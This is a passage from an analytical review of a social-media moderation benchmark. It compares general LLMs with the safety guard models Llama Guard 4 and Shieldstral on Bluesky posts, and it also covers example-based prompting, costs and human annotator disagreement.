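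Some of the improvement may be specific to these annotators. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the team had Claude Sonnet draft most of the prompt's rules from Hive's documentation and took others from Bluesky's transparency report. These rules exempt crude exaggeration and dark humour, and the annotators' own guidelines also treated untargeted strong language as safe. The models may have improved partly because the prompt described how this team made its decisions. A platform could benefit similarly by writing down how its own reviewers decide.

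### Earlier decisions as examples

In another set of tests, the models received short definitions and examples of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, ten for each label, plus ten safe posts. The team chose the examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how closely they resembled the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 on random posts was 0.59, compared with 0.60 with the full written policy. Gemma's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31 and its F1 from 0.52 to 0.47. GPT-5.6's F1 barely changed, at 0.42 compared with 0.41.

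Across ten models, closely matching examples produced the highest false-positive rate, at 28.7%, compared with 17.2% for random examples and 13.6% for typical ones. The team suggests that the models matched words and images superficially instead of judging the content. The result is surprising because Mazzoni and Failla found that similar earlier decisions helped Jev to name the rule a comment had broken.

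The choice of examples suggests two further explanations. All the safe examples came from organisations, so an ordinary user's joke probably looked more like the posts Bluesky had labelled than like the safe ones. The examples also used Bluesky's own labels, and the annotators disagreed with about half of its "rude" labels. A model that learned from those examples would flag more rudeness than the annotators did, and "rude" accounted for 43% of all false alarms in these tests. Including ordinary posts that reviewers had decided to leave alone might work better.

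Using examples was also more expensive. Running Gemini on the whole benchmark cost $113 with typical examples and $41 with the full written policy, while GPT-5.6 cost $2,001 and $63. Gemma slowed from about 49 posts a minute to about 10 with examples. The stronger models did as well, or nearly as well, with the best written policy.

### Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral against general models

The comparison most relevant to specialised training is between the two guard models and the models that Majumdar and colleagues describe as the guards' bases. Llama Guard 4 ran once with its own taxonomy and once with Bluesky's policy, and the other models used Bluesky's policy. The counts are again calculated from the published rates.

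| Model | Unsafe random posts caught, of 24 | False alarms, of 964 | F1, random | F1, moderated | F1, near-moderated | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | 23 | 315 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 7.3% |
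| Mistral | 21 | 75 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.6% |

The team concludes that specialised safety models do not outperform general ones at platform moderation, and suggests that training a guard on a fixed taxonomy limits its ability to adapt. But the two guards make opposite errors. Llama Guard 4 misses many violations, while Shieldstral finds nearly all of them but also flags a third of the harmless posts.

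The exact F1 scores on random posts should be treated with caution because there were few violations, but the main differences between models don't depend on those scores. In the moderated and near-moderated groups, which contain hundreds of unsafe posts, Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy caught 61% and 52% of the unsafe posts, while Llama 4 caught 96% and 93%. The difference between Shieldstral's 315 false alarms and Mistral's 75 is also far too large to be chance. The difference on random posts between Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy (62 false alarms) and Llama 4 (46) is less certain.

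Neither guard was designed mainly for social media. Meta built Llama Guard 4 to classify requests to AI systems and the systems' responses. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Shieldstral was originally meant to screen training data and moderate a chatbot's inputs and outputs. But Shieldstral's training data included hate speech and content moderation datasets, so social media posts were closer to its training data than to Llama Guard 4's.

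Unfamiliar material may explain some of Llama Guard's errors, but its false-alarm rate was no higher than usual. On Meta's own test of AI responses in English, it flagged 11% of safe items, the same share as on random Bluesky posts when it used its own taxonomy. It caught 69% of violations in that test but only 41% in a test with single images, so it was already weak on images, which make up much of what Bluesky moderates. Whatever its cause, the poor result matters to an operator who wants a ready-made filter for social media.

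#### Whether safety training caused Llama Guard's misses

Llama Guard 4 differs from Llama 4 Scout in architecture as well as training. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), Meta removed Scout's routed experts, which process only some of the tokens, and kept the one shared expert in each layer. Meta then trained the result for safety classification without any further general training. Scout had 16 routed experts per layer, so removing them took out a large part of the network. The comparison also used the version of Scout trained to follow instructions, whereas Meta made Llama Guard 4 from the earlier pretrained version.

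The prompts also differed slightly, because Llama Guard received Bluesky's definitions and detailed rules but not the reasons. Omitting the reasons probably made little difference, because the rules helped the general models more than the reasons did, and the rules covered the posts that Llama Guard missed.

Llama Guard's misses give some support to the team's explanation. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, it often passed targeted insults, nudity and graphic images that Llama 4 flagged. Meta's taxonomy has no category for rudeness, ordinary nudity or gore, so a guard still applying its old categories would make these mistakes. Pruning seems less likely to cause such a selective failure, although a weaker model might also do worst on milder violations.

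Llama Guard responded somewhat to the new policy. It flagged 4.5% of safe posts, down from 15.3%, and its recall rose in all three groups that contained violations. The results are good evidence that this guard adapts poorly, but they can't separate the effects of safety training and pruning. A fairer test would be to give the pruned model general instruction training instead of safety training and run it on the same posts.

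#### Shieldstral's ten questions

The case against Shieldstral is much weaker. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card lists a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters as its base. The only Mistral AI models in the ModerationBench list have 24 billion parameters, and the team's citation for "Mistral" is to Mistral Small 3.2. The comparison therefore appears to be with a general model several times larger than Shieldstral's base. In Mistral AI's ablation, the base model answered "no" to every question, so it might have caught nothing on Bluesky without different instructions.

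The procedures also differed. The general model read each post once and chose one label. Shieldstral answered ten yes-or-no questions about each post, one for each harm, and the post counted as unsafe if any answer scored 0.5 or more. If each question wrongly flags a share q of harmless posts, and the errors are independent, the share flagged by at least one question is

1 − (1 − q)^10

If q is 3.9%, this comes to about 33%, which is Shieldstral's false-positive rate on random posts. Real errors will overlap, so some questions must have a rate above 3.9%, but ten fairly accurate answers can still produce a very poor overall verdict.

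The team also put Bluesky's whole policy in the instruction field, although the training instructions shown in *Shieldstral* only briefly state the task and its strictness.

A higher threshold would remove some of Shieldstral's false alarms, and because the model caught 23 of the 24 violations, it could miss a few more and still have high recall. Results at a single threshold can't show whether it could match Mistral's precision without losing most of that recall, because that depends on how well its scores separate safe from unsafe posts. The result is a reason for operators who run Shieldstral with one question per harm not to rely on the default threshold, but it is not evidence that safety training made the model worse.

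Majumdar and colleagues did not test any guard model that reasons about a supplied policy. Nemotron 3.5 would be a natural addition because it accepts images, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text.

### Different readings of one policy

Some errors in ModerationBench are matters of interpretation. One post says that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat because it promotes violence, while Qwen3.5 allowed it as a provocative political opinion. Both models had the full policy, which contains a passage supporting each verdict.

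The two models usually agreed, scoring 0.78 for exact labels on moderated posts by Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. In most disagreements, Gemma either called an image sexual or figurative where Qwen called it pornographic, or flagged as rude a post that Qwen labelled safe. When the team asked the models to quote the rules behind their decisions, the models cited similar rules where they agreed and quite different ones where they disagreed. Each model quoted only about half of the policy's 177 rules. The models gave these quotations after the verdict, so they may be justifications rather than the rules that determined it.

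Two members of the team judged which model had made the better decision each time the models disagreed, but agreement between the two people was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27. On posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, the two team members preferred the same decision in 40% of cases.

Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, found that agreement between people varied similarly on Bluesky posts. They tested only English text posts that were not replies, which avoids missing conversational context. For rudeness, they used 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled and 786 that it had not. Bluesky's moderators agreed with one researcher on 92% of posts and with the other on 83%, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 85%. Labels from seven general models matched Bluesky's on 84% to 89% of posts, which is within the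 human range.

One of the seven was gpt-oss-20b, the base model of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. It agreed with Bluesky on 84% of posts in the rudeness test, 98% in the intolerance test and 96% in the threat test. Chou and colleagues excluded 43 posts in the rudeness test on which it reached the 10,000-token limit without giving an answer. Violations were also much more common in the samples than on the platform, where Bluesky had labelled only 26 of 4.3 million comparable posts as rude. Several models flagged 4% of the posts that all the human reviewers considered acceptable. A model that flagged the rest of the 4.3 million posts at that rate would produce more than 170,000 flags. Some of those posts would be rude, since Bluesky misses many, but the total is far higher than a reader would expect from the agreement figures.

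Human disagreement also limits what any model could score on ModerationBench's random posts. The overall kappa of 0.813 includes the other groups, where many violations are obvious. On the random posts, the two annotators initially disagreed about 31, which is more than the 27 they finally counted as unsafe. If both had flagged all 27 from the start, and the 31 were extra posts that only one of them flagged, the F1 of one annotator measured against the other would have been

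2 × 27 / (2 × 27 + 31) = 0.64

The true figure was probably lower, because the annotators likely disagreed at first on some of the 27 posts. Gemini, at 0.60, therefore agreed with the final labels about as well as the annotators first agreed with each other. Clearer rules for rudeness and threats might raise scores on these posts more than a better model would.
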